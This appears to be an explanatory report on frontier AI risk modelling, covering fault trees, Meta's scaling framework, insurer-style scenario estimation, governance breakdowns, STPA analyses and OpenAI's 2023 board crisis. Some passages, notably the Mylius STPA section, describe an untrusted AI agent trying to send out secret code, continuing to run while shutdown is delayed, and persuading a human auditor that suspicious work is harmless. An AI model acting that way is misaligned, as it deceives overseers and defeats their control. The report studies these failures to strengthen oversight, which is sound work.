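Better testing, which engineers would probably suggest first, achieves almost nothing here. A fifth barrier cuts the risk by only a little more than half, not by the nine-tenths one might expect, because it fails under the same pressure as the others. Protecting the shut-off reduces the risk nearly as much and may cost much less. The company could give the shut-off decision to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, and forbid the launch team to overrule that person.

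The objection still applies to a company that makes the list but doesn't act on it. Engineers can't fix launch pressure as they would a faulty part, and managers may agree that it is a problem and then do nothing. An AI developer could adopt the UK rule's requirement to act on an unacceptable risk, but it would have to decide before the exercise how much risk it accepts.

### Meta's outcomes-led method

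The closest published practice is in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then works out threat scenarios, which are the causal pathways that might be enough to produce each outcome. For each scenario, it identifies what a model would have to be able or inclined to do and designs evaluations to measure that.

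In one outcome, people with low or moderate skills obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact. In one scenario, a small group gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. The model might contribute graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material to non-experts, so Meta tests for such abilities.

Mapping pathways to harm is common among AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the practice in *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) as an adaptation of threat modelling in cybersecurity and national security. Meta has been unusually explicit about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published policies and gave Meta the highest mark for risk modelling, though only 41%. It scored an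 earlier version of Meta's policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, which was already structured around catastrophic outcomes.

Fault trees help explain one of the changes in version 2. Meta used to judge a model mainly by whether it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the model is an essential factor. It now mainly considers whether the model would "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. Roughly, the old standard applied only if the model appeared in every cut set, and the new one can apply if it appears in some. A model that helped a group build a weapon it could also build without AI would have been less likely to meet the old standard than the new one.

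Meta comes closest to a reverse stress test when it deals with loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and can't feasibly regain that ability. The outcomes it considers are failures of the technical and organisational measures that keep people in control. It currently works with two, losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor the model in operation. In one scenario for the first outcome, new capabilities emerge faster than the organisation's evaluation processes can handle.

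That would be a failure of the company as much as of the model. Yet Meta assesses the danger by testing the model, starting with whether it can complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. In its framework, Meta promises the director in charge of risk enough people, money and computing power, but it describes no exercise to test whether the evaluators would keep up.

Meta's main omission is that it doesn't ask how several of its own barriers could fail together. It works backward from a catastrophe only as far as the model's abilities. As an illustration of what it would accept from one barrier, Meta gives a refusal rate of at least 80% on a set of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% when testers use typical attacks to get around the safeguards. A company needs such figures, but each describes only one barrier.

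A team running a reverse stress test at Meta might begin with the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who assign the model's risk level and decide on its deployment. Under a reporting procedure that Meta is still developing, employees' reports that the company has broken its own framework would go to both officials and to an internal governance team. The board also oversees the company's compliance, so the two officials aren't the only safeguard. But pressure that affected both of them could weaken the risk rating, the deployment decision and the handling of employees' reports, just as launch pressure does at the biology company.

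Other omissions are deliberate. Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios for security reasons, so outsiders can't check whether a pathway is missing. It also restricts the framework to outcomes that meet four criteria:

- Meta can trace a plausible pathway to the outcome and simulate at least part of it.
- The harm would be catastrophic.
- Nobody could currently cause the outcome, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.
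- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

Meta handles slower or partly reversible harms through other processes. The framework ranks models by risk but doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios. None of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues reviewed had published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

The method rates a model together with its safeguards. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) found that the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards. Meta judged that the safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model.

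Version 2 may no longer be current, because in October 2026 Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" as the standard for the company's newest models. The approach seems to have changed little, since Meta still assessed cybersecurity, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control, and compared the risk before and after safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

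### When nobody has imagined the failure

A reverse stress test can start only from a failure that somebody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues see a related problem with fault trees. Classical methods like this rely on engineers being able to mostly specify in advance how a system will fail. They can do that for a machine with well-understood parts, but a language model operates in open-ended settings, reaches its answers in ways that people can't easily inspect, and can fail in ways that hide the error. Meta acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat scenario.

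Meta's approach to loss of control is a partial answer. Meta starts from the loss of control itself, because many routes to catastrophe involve the same few failures. It doesn't try to list every catastrophe that an uncontrolled AI system might cause, many of which it considers unforeseeable. The biology company could do the same. If it started from "nobody could turn off the biology features for a whole day", it would need no theory about pathogens or customers, and it would probably still discover the duty manager's reluctance in launch week.

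A more systematic search for failures would also help. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts an approach from the nuclear industry to AI. Assessors go through a structured list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than beginning with a few familiar scenarios. They then trace pathways forward from the system's features and backward from the harm. Jackson and colleagues call the method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of those colleagues, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

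Neither approach will catch a harm that nobody has listed and that bypasses every control the company has. To find such harms, the company depends on forward-looking scenarios and on news of what has gone wrong elsewhere. When the team learns of a new failure from either source, it can put that failure at the top of a new tree and, if it has no barriers to list underneath, make building them its first priority.

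## Attempts to put probabilities and losses on AI scenarios

A company that draws a new tree for every failure it hears of will soon have more failures than it can work on, so it needs a way to compare them. The biology company has estimated that a customer seeking help with a pathogen has about a 1 in 285 chance of getting past all four barriers. To compare this failure with, say, the theft of its model, the company also needs to know how often such customers try and how much harm they do.

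Suppose four customers try each year, and one in a hundred of those who succeed causes an outbreak that costs the world $200 billion. The company should then expect to contribute to an outbreak about once in 7,100 years, at an average cost to the world of $28 million a year. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented, but if the managers had a similar figure for theft, they could rank the two risks.

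Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that developers should always join scenarios to estimates in this way. They think developers need scenarios to get a full picture of the risk and estimates to make decisions about trade-offs. They find that most researchers do the two separately and put numbers on whatever is easiest to measure. The estimates that developers publish mostly measure what a model can do, which is only one input to an estimate of risk.

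Touzet and colleagues give several reasons for using numbers. With them, managers can rank scenarios, weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, and find the step at which AI adds most to the danger, so that they can put a safeguard there. Analysts can also state their uncertainty and compare a numerical estimate with later incidents and experiments. Touzet and colleagues don't claim that numbers are more accurate than words, and they warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise.

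There is little public evidence that frontier AI developers estimate the probabilities and losses of AI scenarios. The twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues reviewed had published no such estimates, though they may have kept some private.

### Storytellers and underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work between two groups. One, called the Agency, writes detailed stories about catastrophes. The other, made up of insurance underwriters, then estimates how likely each story is and how much it would cost. The Agency combines these estimates with what is known about real events, publishes the story and the updated figures, and starts on another story. The Agency could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, and AI companies could use the results to examine their own products.

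The proposal responds to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each new story moves a catastrophe from the unknown to the imagined, where somebody can estimate it.

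Insurers in the United States already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The description specified the street corner, the time of day, the amount of explosive and the wind speed. No such attack has happened, but the insurers could compare the affected area with their policies and add up the property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers.

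This exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate losses but not probabilities. They also counted only their own losses, which for injured workers meant medical expenses alone. An AI developer that copied the exercise would learn what losses a catastrophe might cause the company and its insurers, which could be small compared with the losses to everyone else.

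Carpenter and colleagues want each story to set out the events in order, who or what acts at each point, and the circumstances. At least one event should depend on a choice that, if made differently, would have prevented the catastrophe. In their AI example, a terrorist uses a model to select a nerve agent, makes it in a laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 passengers. If somebody were watching for the request to the model, security agencies could check laboratories and warn the transit system. Carpenter and colleagues don't estimate how likely this attack is or what it would cost.

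### The mathematics of dark speculation

For one kind of risk, Carpenter and colleagues write the running total of gains and losses as

X = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the outbreak example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Time, in years | 1 |
| α | Steady trend in the ordinary, gradual part of the risk | Left out |
| σw(t) | Random ups and downs around that trend | Left out |
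| N | Number of catastrophes up to time t | Nearly always 0 |
| Z₁, Z₂ and so on | Loss from each catastrophe | $200 billion each |
| λ | Average number of catastrophes per year | 0.00014 |
| ξ | Average loss per catastrophe | $200 billion |
| π | Share of the imagined risk that an analyst notices without writing scenarios | 0.25 |

The exercise deliberately ignores gradual change and concentrates on catastrophes, which cost an average of λξ a year, where λ is the number expected per year and ξ is the average loss from each. For catastrophes that have happened, analysts can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the years of observation, and ξ by averaging the losses. Imagined catastrophes have no such records, so the underwriters' judgements replace both estimates. In the outbreak example, λξ is the $28 million a year.

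Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't write scenarios but may notice some of the risk anyway. The difference between her estimate and the underwriters' is

(π − 1)λξ,

added up over all the kinds of risk. With π at 0.25, this is minus $21 million, so she expects losses of $7 million a year instead of $28 million. She also underestimates how much losses vary. The variance of a year's losses is λ(s² + ξ²), where s is the standard deviation of the loss from one catastrophe to another, and she picks up only the share π of it. If every outbreak costs exactly $200 billion, the standard deviation of a year's losses is about $2.4 billion, and she puts it at $1.2 billion.

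The result is close to true by definition, because it measures her error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true figure. Carpenter and colleagues allow the underwriters to misjudge losses, but assume that these mistakes average out to zero. They won't if the underwriters all err in the same direction. If customers try only a tenth as often as the underwriters believe, the true figure is $2.8 million a year, and the analyst who wrote no scenarios is much closer to it than the underwriters are.

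Carpenter and colleagues recognise that an inflated estimate could lead a regulator to delay or ban AI without good reason. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, when a single alarming story has more weight in the average. Their main protection is to separate the storytellers from the underwriters, who can then judge a vivid story to be very unlikely. This helps only if the underwriters are more sceptical than the storytellers.

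Carpenter and colleagues calculate what the analyst misses by averaging the stories within each category of risk and then adding the categories together, so the stories also have to be sorted carefully. If the biology company put two separate routes to an outbreak in one category, it would average risks that it should add. If it wrote up the same outbreak as both a launch-pressure story and a price-war story, and put the two in different categories, it would count the outbreak twice.

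They also derive a rule for when to stop writing stories. Another story is worth writing if the cost of writing and estimating it is no more than the expected gain from better estimates, better safeguards and keeping options open. They expect the gains to be largest early on if other people gradually notice the same risks. A company can't apply the rule exactly, because it doesn't know what a story is worth until somebody has thought of it.

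Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several limitations that would matter to a developer. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, but attacks may cluster after somebody discovers a new method. An AI system working against its developers might also choose a harm that isn't among the published stories. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, which conflicts with publishing every round.

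They also assume that decision-makers are risk-neutral, so only the average loss matters. A company with billions in revenue might regard $28 million a year as an ordinary expense, although in this example it is the average annual loss from a possible $200 billion disaster.

The paper includes no simulation and no estimates for any AI scenario. It proposes a way to organise the work and proves that leaving out imagined risks lowers the total, but it offers no evidence that underwriters can judge such risks accurately.

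### Bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask for less precise estimates in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors look for hazards by working through a list of a system's features, then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and another of severity. They also record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. The workbook is available to developers, evaluators and regulators.

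They use bands because engineers can't calculate an AI model's failure rate as they would a power grid's. A grid has generators, transformers and breakers with known or modelled failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into such parts.

If each band covers a factor of ten, the biology company's outbreak falls between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. The company could underestimate the number of customers by a factor of seven and still have the right band. Treating the four barriers as independent would give 1 in 62,500, which is in the band below, so the mistake would show even on a coarse scale. But the estimate is close enough to the edge of its band that halving the number of customers would also move it down a band, and managers might read too much into that change.

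### What risk modellers still can't do

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts that produced a long list of unsolved problems. Some of the people who wrote up the workshop also worked on the proposals by Touzet and Wisakanto, so these are largely problems acknowledged by people who want risk modelling to succeed.

The most serious problem is that nobody can check the results. An insurer can compare its flood model with flood records, but there are no records of the AI catastrophes that these models describe, and the models are meant to prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual steps instead. For example, researchers can give novice hackers access to an AI model, measure how much their performance improves, and compare that with the improvement assumed in the risk model. This would improve only the estimate for that step.

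Expert judgement has to fill much of the gap, and suitable experts are scarce. For the biology company, experts would need to understand both pathogens and how people use AI models. Some researchers have tried using language models instead. Jackson and colleagues call the early results promising but note that it is circular to ask AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems.

Most current risk models also assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But modelling these connections quickly becomes laborious, because 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 parameters form 45.

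A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how events affect one another's probabilities, can represent such connections. It needs a table of probabilities for each event, and the table for an event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 rows. Standard networks also can't include feedback loops, which are common in real attacks. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends 100 phishing messages and fails. If the attacker learns from those failures, the next message is more likely to work, and an analyst who treats every attempt alike will underestimate the risk.

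Cybersecurity has some of the most developed examples. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and colleagues that starts with historical data on attacks. Experts then give ranges for how much a given score on a hacking test would change the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step, or the damage. A computer draws thousands of values from these ranges and calculates a range for the yearly damage. Barrett and colleagues applied the method and found that AI increased the risk across several types of attack, sometimes by making attackers more capable and sometimes by letting them work faster or bringing in more of them. But such a model is hard to test against history because sources disagree widely about the damage from past attacks.

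### Catastrophes missing from the list

A company could estimate every scenario on its list correctly and still underestimate its total risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this objection to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, published the essay in a series whose writers speak only for themselves.

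They argue that the frameworks list particular dangers and guard against them, but don't estimate how much danger the list leaves out. Google DeepMind, for example, derived its capability thresholds from the main "foreseeable paths" to severe harm. But capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may also have crossed one that nobody thought to include, and the safeguards for the listed threshold may do nothing about the other danger.

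Collman and colleagues' clearest example comes from Anthropic's March 2025 framework. Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat posing substantial risk. It also recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues point out that this lack of understanding makes the risk uncertain and doesn't justify treating it as small.

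The frameworks they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and Meta has since replaced its own. Their objection still applies to any version, because no revision can make a list of unknown dangers complete. It also doesn't depend on their belief that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, a belief that many people who accept the objection would dispute.

*Dark Speculation* has the same gap. Its total covers only catastrophes that have been observed or imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that writing many stories could make analysts overconfident about the rest. Participants in the workshop likewise thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can't show that a release is safe, but it can be enough reason to stop one, provided that the estimates for the listed scenarios aren't too high, since any missing scenarios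 would only add to the total.

Collman and colleagues still want developers to publish a numerical estimate of the total risk, including the part developers can't describe, even if the estimate is a guess. Rogero also worked with Wisakanto on the probabilistic framework, so this is partly a dispute among supporters of quantification about what the total should include.

A company could roughly estimate how much its list of scenarios leaves out by counting how many of its past incidents and near misses were not on the list beforehand. If 6 of the last 20 were missing, it would have little reason to think that its list of catastrophes was nearly complete. Minor incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes, but the count would at least measure how well the company had foreseen past incidents.

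Touzet and colleagues suggest that AI safety rules shouldn't rely on estimates alone. In the five industries they compared, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. They would like the same for AI, but developers can't yet give such guarantees because they don't understand the inner workings of their models well enough.

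### What rough numbers are good for

Even rough numerical estimates can help people notice disagreements they would miss if they used only words. Two of the biology company's managers might both call an outbreak "very unlikely" when one means 1 in 700 a year and the other means 1 in 70,000. If each estimates every step, they may find that they agree about the barriers and disagree only about how many customers will try. The company can investigate that question by looking through old requests.

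Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument for building several risk models with different assumptions. If the models agree, analysts can be more confident in the result, though the gain is smaller if the same experts supplied the figures for all of them. Analysts learn which assumptions matter when the models disagree. Two models may also give very different figures for yearly damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, and that order may be all a company needs to choose a safeguard.

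The biology company's choice between better testing and a protected shut-off shows when this works. The choice depends on how strong launch pressure is. The number of customers and the loss from an outbreak don't affect it, because they multiply the risk equally under both options. If pressure raises each barrier's chance of failure to 0.5, protecting the shut-off is clearly better. If pressure raises it only to 0.3, better testing is slightly better, with a risk per customer of 1 in 1,681 against 1 in 1,538. The company should therefore find out how its barriers perform in launch week before it chooses.

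Deciding whether to release the model is harder than choosing a safeguard because it depends on the size of the risk. Errors in the estimated number of customers or the cost of an outbreak did not affect the choice of safeguard, but they could change the release decision.

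## Including failures of management and governance in the scenarios

An accurate risk estimate does not prevent harm if the company disregards it and releases the model. Analysts leave out this possibility when they write scenarios in which everyone follows the company's policy.

Suppose the biology company's policy is to hold back any model that its tests show to be dangerous. The tests catch 90% of dangerous models, and when they catch one, managers follow the policy 80% of the time. With these invented figures, the company holds back 72% of dangerous models and releases 28%. An analyst who assumed that managers always follow the policy would expect it to release only 10%. Even if the tests caught 99% of dangerous models, the company would release about 21% of them.

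### How companies depart from their policies

Governance breakdown takes at least six forms, and each could happen at the biology company:

| Breakdown | What the policy requires | What happens instead |
|---|---|---|
| Managers cut testing short | Testers finish the biology tests before the launch | With the launch on Monday, managers cut three weeks of tests to four days and promise to run the rest afterwards |
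| A warning stops at middle management | Reviewers' concerns reach the safety officer | A reviewer reports that 9,000 requests are waiting, and her manager passes this on as "some delays" |
| Leaders overrule a safety body | The safety committee decides whether a model is ready | The committee votes to wait, and the chief executive releases the model to "selected customers" who account for most of the company's sales |
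| The board lacks information or power | The board oversees major releases | Directors receive a two-page summary after the launch, and can object only by dismissing the chief executive |
| Key staff leave | Qualified testers interpret the results | The only two people who understand the biology tests join a rival in the same month |
| The company changes the policy when it begins to bind | A model that crosses the capability threshold gets stronger safeguards | The model crosses the threshold, and a week later the company raises the threshold |

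Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe similar problems in the *STPA Handbook* and consider them fairly common in engineering organisations. Project managers skip milestone reviews to stay on schedule and assume that the next phase will cover them. Risk analysis becomes a formality, and managers assign it to new engineers who lack the experience to do it well. Decision-makers ignore warnings, especially unwelcome ones. These observations come from other industries, but none of the problems depends on what the organisation makes.

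A governance failure is hardest to recognise when the company changes its policy, because it complies with its policy the whole time. The company may also have a good reason for the change, such as evidence that a test measures the wrong thing. A scenario writer can ask whether the company would have made the same change if the model had scored below the threshold.

The breakdowns also make one another worse. Once the two experienced testers have left, the remaining staff may not notice that the shortened tests omit the most important part. Launch pressure, which weakened all four barriers in the fault tree, could cause several of these breakdowns in the same week.

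### Safety as a problem of control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), one of the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett selected, helps analysts search for such breakdowns. It treats accidents as failures of control, in which nobody keeps the system within safe limits. These failures can happen even if every part works.

Leveson and Thomas use the Mars Polar Lander to show that an accident can happen without any part breaking. The spacecraft's legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected, and the software had done what its requirements specified.

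Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected fault trees for this reason when they analysed a typical frontier AI developer. Fault trees and STPA differ less in practice than in theory, because a team can put any cause it thinks of into a fault tree, including a manager's decision. STPA's advantage is that it prompts the team to think of more causes.

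An analysis begins by identifying losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people affected would find unacceptable, and a hazard is a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For the biology company, the loss might be deaths in an outbreak, and the hazard might be that a model with dangerous knowledge is on sale without a working filter. The company can control whether the filter works, but not whether a terrorist tries to become a customer.

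The analysts also draw a boundary around the parts of the system that the organisation can influence. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a construction company repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the house next door. An AI developer's choice of boundary determines whether the analysis covers management. If the analysts draw it around only the model and the filter, they will treat the chief executive's decisions as fixed.

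Next, the analysts draw a diagram of who controls whom, with commands running down and feedback running up. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program. It acts on assumptions about the thing it controls, and those assumptions may be wrong or out of date.

The analysts then take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. At the biology company, the duty manager can order engineers to turn off the biology features, and this command could go wrong as follows:

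- The duty manager never gives the order, although doubtful requests have passed the limit.
- The duty manager gives the order during a real outbreak, when hospital laboratories depend on the features.
- The order comes three days after the alarm, when the customer already has what he wanted.
- The duty manager turns the features back on for a sales demonstration, before the engineers have fixed the filter.

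Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios that explain why each of these might happen. The duty manager may not have seen the figures, may have seen them and believed that the reviewers were coping, or may have given the order to someone who didn't carry it out. The analysts work backward, as in a reverse stress test, but they start from a bad decision instead of a catastrophe, so they can find a dangerous weakness in management before anyone has worked out which catastrophe it would cause.

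Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found every scenario those methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing, particularly ones done at AI companies.

### One loop from the engineer to the board

Suppose the biology company has already released its model when an engineer discovers that it gives dangerous answers in nine out of ten trials. The finding has to travel up to the board, and an order to turn off the biology features has to travel back down. Something could go wrong at every link:

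| Link | What should happen | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer to product manager | The engineer reports the finding | The engineer marks it "preliminary", so the manager waits for a second run |
| Product manager to safety officer | The manager passes on the biology result | The manager reports the average for all subjects, in which the biology result barely shows |
| Safety officer to chief executive | The officer advises turning off the features | The average looks only slightly worse, so the officer asks for a review |
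| Chief executive to board | The chief executive explains the danger | The chief executive mentions a routine review at the end of a long report |
| Board to chief executive | The board orders the company to turn off the features | The directors ask for an update at their next meeting, in three months |
| Chief executive to product manager | The chief executive passes on the order | The chief executive stops sales to new biology customers, so existing ones keep their access |
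| Product manager to engineer | An engineer turns off the features and confirms it | The manager writes to an engineer who has left, and nobody checks |

Most of the failures in this loop would look excusable on their own, and nobody lies or refuses an order. Fixing one step would achieve little, because the message would get lost at the next.

The loop can also fail because it is slow. If everyone passes on the right message but each of the seven links takes two days, the features stay on for two weeks. Carlucci and colleagues call this procedural delay, where someone correctly sees the need to act but the decision procedure takes so long that the action comes too late. If the engineer could report directly to the safety officer, and the officer could order the features off, the chain would have two links and the delay would fall to four days.

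Leveson and Thomas recommend giving staff independent routes for raising technical risks and having an independent authority, instead of the project manager, decide whether a project has passed a milestone. Someone more senior than the project manager would settle disputes between the manager and that authority.

They also suggest turning the assumptions behind a safety system into warning signs. In one of their examples, a chemical company decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. The catalyst's composition changed over the years and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it, yet the engineers who designed a new plant still treated it as inert. That plant later had a serious accident involving the catalyst.

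The biology company's equivalent might be the assumption that the safety officer can stop a launch. Somebody should regularly check how often the officer has tried to stop one and what happened, and the company should decide beforehand what it will do if the findings are bad. If the officer has never tried, the assumption is untested.

### What STPA has found about frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a company that uses an AI agent to run its own research experiments. Nobody knows whether the agent is trustworthy, and the danger is that it sends the company's secret code to outsiders. Mylius took this set-up from a published sketch of a safety case. He treated the company as the system and the internet as outside it, and he excluded the design and testing of safeguards before the agent is deployed.

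He listed six losses and 18 hazards, then concentrated on one loss, that of intellectual property, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. He chose four unsafe control actions from the resulting list as illustrations and wrote a loss scenario for each.

In the scenario most relevant to governance, the team that runs the safeguards catches the agent trying to send out code but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish important research. Mylius gives several reasons this could happen: the team believes closer monitoring will be enough, the security staff lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research leaders resist, and decision-makers underestimate the damage. The agent keeps running and the code gets out. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor that suspicious work is harmless, and nobody else checks the auditor's decisions.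 The other two scenarios begin with technical faults.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, but his study is a demonstration and offers only limited evidence for this. The safety case sketch was not meant to be complete, so finding causes it omits is not a demanding test, and no other team analysed the same set-up without STPA for comparison. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

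The boundaries of Mylius's analysis also exclude many possible management failures. He left out the work before deployment, so the analysis can't cover a company that cuts its tests short. His list of people and programs omits the chief executive and the board, so resistance from research leaders appears only as an obstacle for the security staff. He does suggest widening the system to include senior leadership and regulators. All six losses he lists fall on the company itself, so harm to everyone else is left out.

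Mylius proposes that developers without a structured method run a small trial, in which one or two people analyse a single threat, compare the results with the hazards the company already knows about, and track the cost. He cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in the company's services. Had they done the analysis earlier, it would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Those incidents concerned service reliability, but the trial suggests that a small team could test whether STPA works for AI.

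Mylius also suggests that companies share their loss scenarios with governments, which could use them to write response plans and run tabletop exercises and simulations. The shutdown scenario would suit these exercises because it specifies who knows about the problem, who can act and what is stopping them. Officials who worked through it might learn to ask who can overrule a company's security staff before accepting an assurance that the staff have the problem under control.

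Carlucci and colleagues extended the analysis to senior management. They combined developers' published safety frameworks, risk reports and legal duties into a description of one typical company, then looked for commands that nobody was named to give. They found four: maintaining the rules on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the regulator.

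They also found that an executive safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found nobody named who can reverse this. In their table, the same officer can restrict deployment when making decisions about scaling, so the gap seems to be in withdrawing a model that is already in use. They found no description of how the officer would learn that a decision had gone wrong. They caution that developers may have assigned all of these duties without saying so publicly.

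Some of the dangers Carlucci and colleagues describe build up without any single bad decision. Staff add exceptions to the access rules and delete alerts that have never caught anything. The volume of AI-written code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each step is reasonable but weakens the safeguards, and nobody calls a crisis meeting. The researchers inferred this pattern from documents about how the work is supposed to happen, so they can't tell whether it occurs at any developer. A company could check by counting its exceptions and comparing the amount of code with its reviewers' time.

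STPA can help a company identify who could stop a release, but it can't determine whether the release should be stopped. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) say their version of the method takes the existence of an AI system as given and doesn't address whether to train or deploy a more capable one.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

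The best-known governance crisis at an AI developer began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he was "not consistently candid in his communications", according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The board also removed its chairman, Greg Brockman, who then resigned as the company's president. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly became interim chief executive.

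The unexplained dismissal threw the company into disarray and set off an employee revolt, according to Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024). The decision to rehire both men came on 21 November, four days after the dismissal. On 29 November, OpenAI announced Altman's formal reinstatement, a new initial board of three, and a non-voting observer's seat for Microsoft, its largest investor (Fortune, 2023).

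A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself. WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, the board acted quickly and did not warn key stakeholders, make a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to respond. It had not expected to destabilise the company.

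Outsiders can't check these findings against the interviews and the more than 30,000 documents that WilmerHale reviewed. But the public events show that a board can have the formal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to make the dismissal last a week. A company that relies on its board as the final safeguard should therefore work through what would happen after the board used that power.

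The biology company could do so with an invented scenario that adds a safety decision to the crisis. On the Friday before a Wednesday launch, the directors learn that the chief executive told them testing of the new model was complete when the biology tests still had two weeks to run.

On Friday evening, the board can dismiss the chief executive, suspend him during an investigation, or keep him and postpone the launch. The directors don't know whether he misled them deliberately. If they remove him, they must also decide who takes over his authority to release the model, and what to tell staff and investors before the news gets out.

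By Sunday afternoon, half of the reviewers have threatened to resign unless the chief executive returns. A tester then reports that the new model has crossed the capability threshold. The acting chief executive can postpone the launch, limit it to a few laboratories, or go ahead in the hope of calming everyone down. If the reviewers leave, nobody will read the requests that the filter holds back.

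On Tuesday morning, the board faces another decision. An investor offers to keep funding the company if the chief executive returns and the directors resign. The directors can refuse, accept, or accept on conditions, for example that the investigation continues and that any postponement of the launch stays in place until the tests are finished.

The company could set two criteria for passing before the exercise starts. At each decision, the participants must be able to name a person who can stop the launch. If the acting chief executive postpones the launch, the postponement must remain in force after the dismissed chief executive returns. Participants can meet both criteria whether or not the directors were right to dismiss him, so they don't have to settle that question to learn from the exercise.

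### Why companies may avoid these scenarios

The people who commission a scenario may not want it to include their own failures. A chief executive has little reason to commission one in which the chief executive ignores a warning, and an employee who writes one may worry about being passed over for promotion. Leveson and Thomas describe a "culture of denial", in which people tell managers only good news because that is all managers want to hear. They also describe a paperwork culture, in which staff produce a lot of analysis that has little effect on the product. A company with either culture could complete a governance scenario every year without learning anything from it.

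A second difficulty is that written scenarios can be used against the company in court. If the biology company writes a scenario in which managers ignore a backlog, and a customer later causes an outbreak during a real backlog, the victims' lawyers could use the document to argue that the company had foreseen the danger. Company lawyers may therefore prefer vague conclusions or no document at all. There is little public evidence of how often fear of lawsuits stops AI developers from writing such scenarios.

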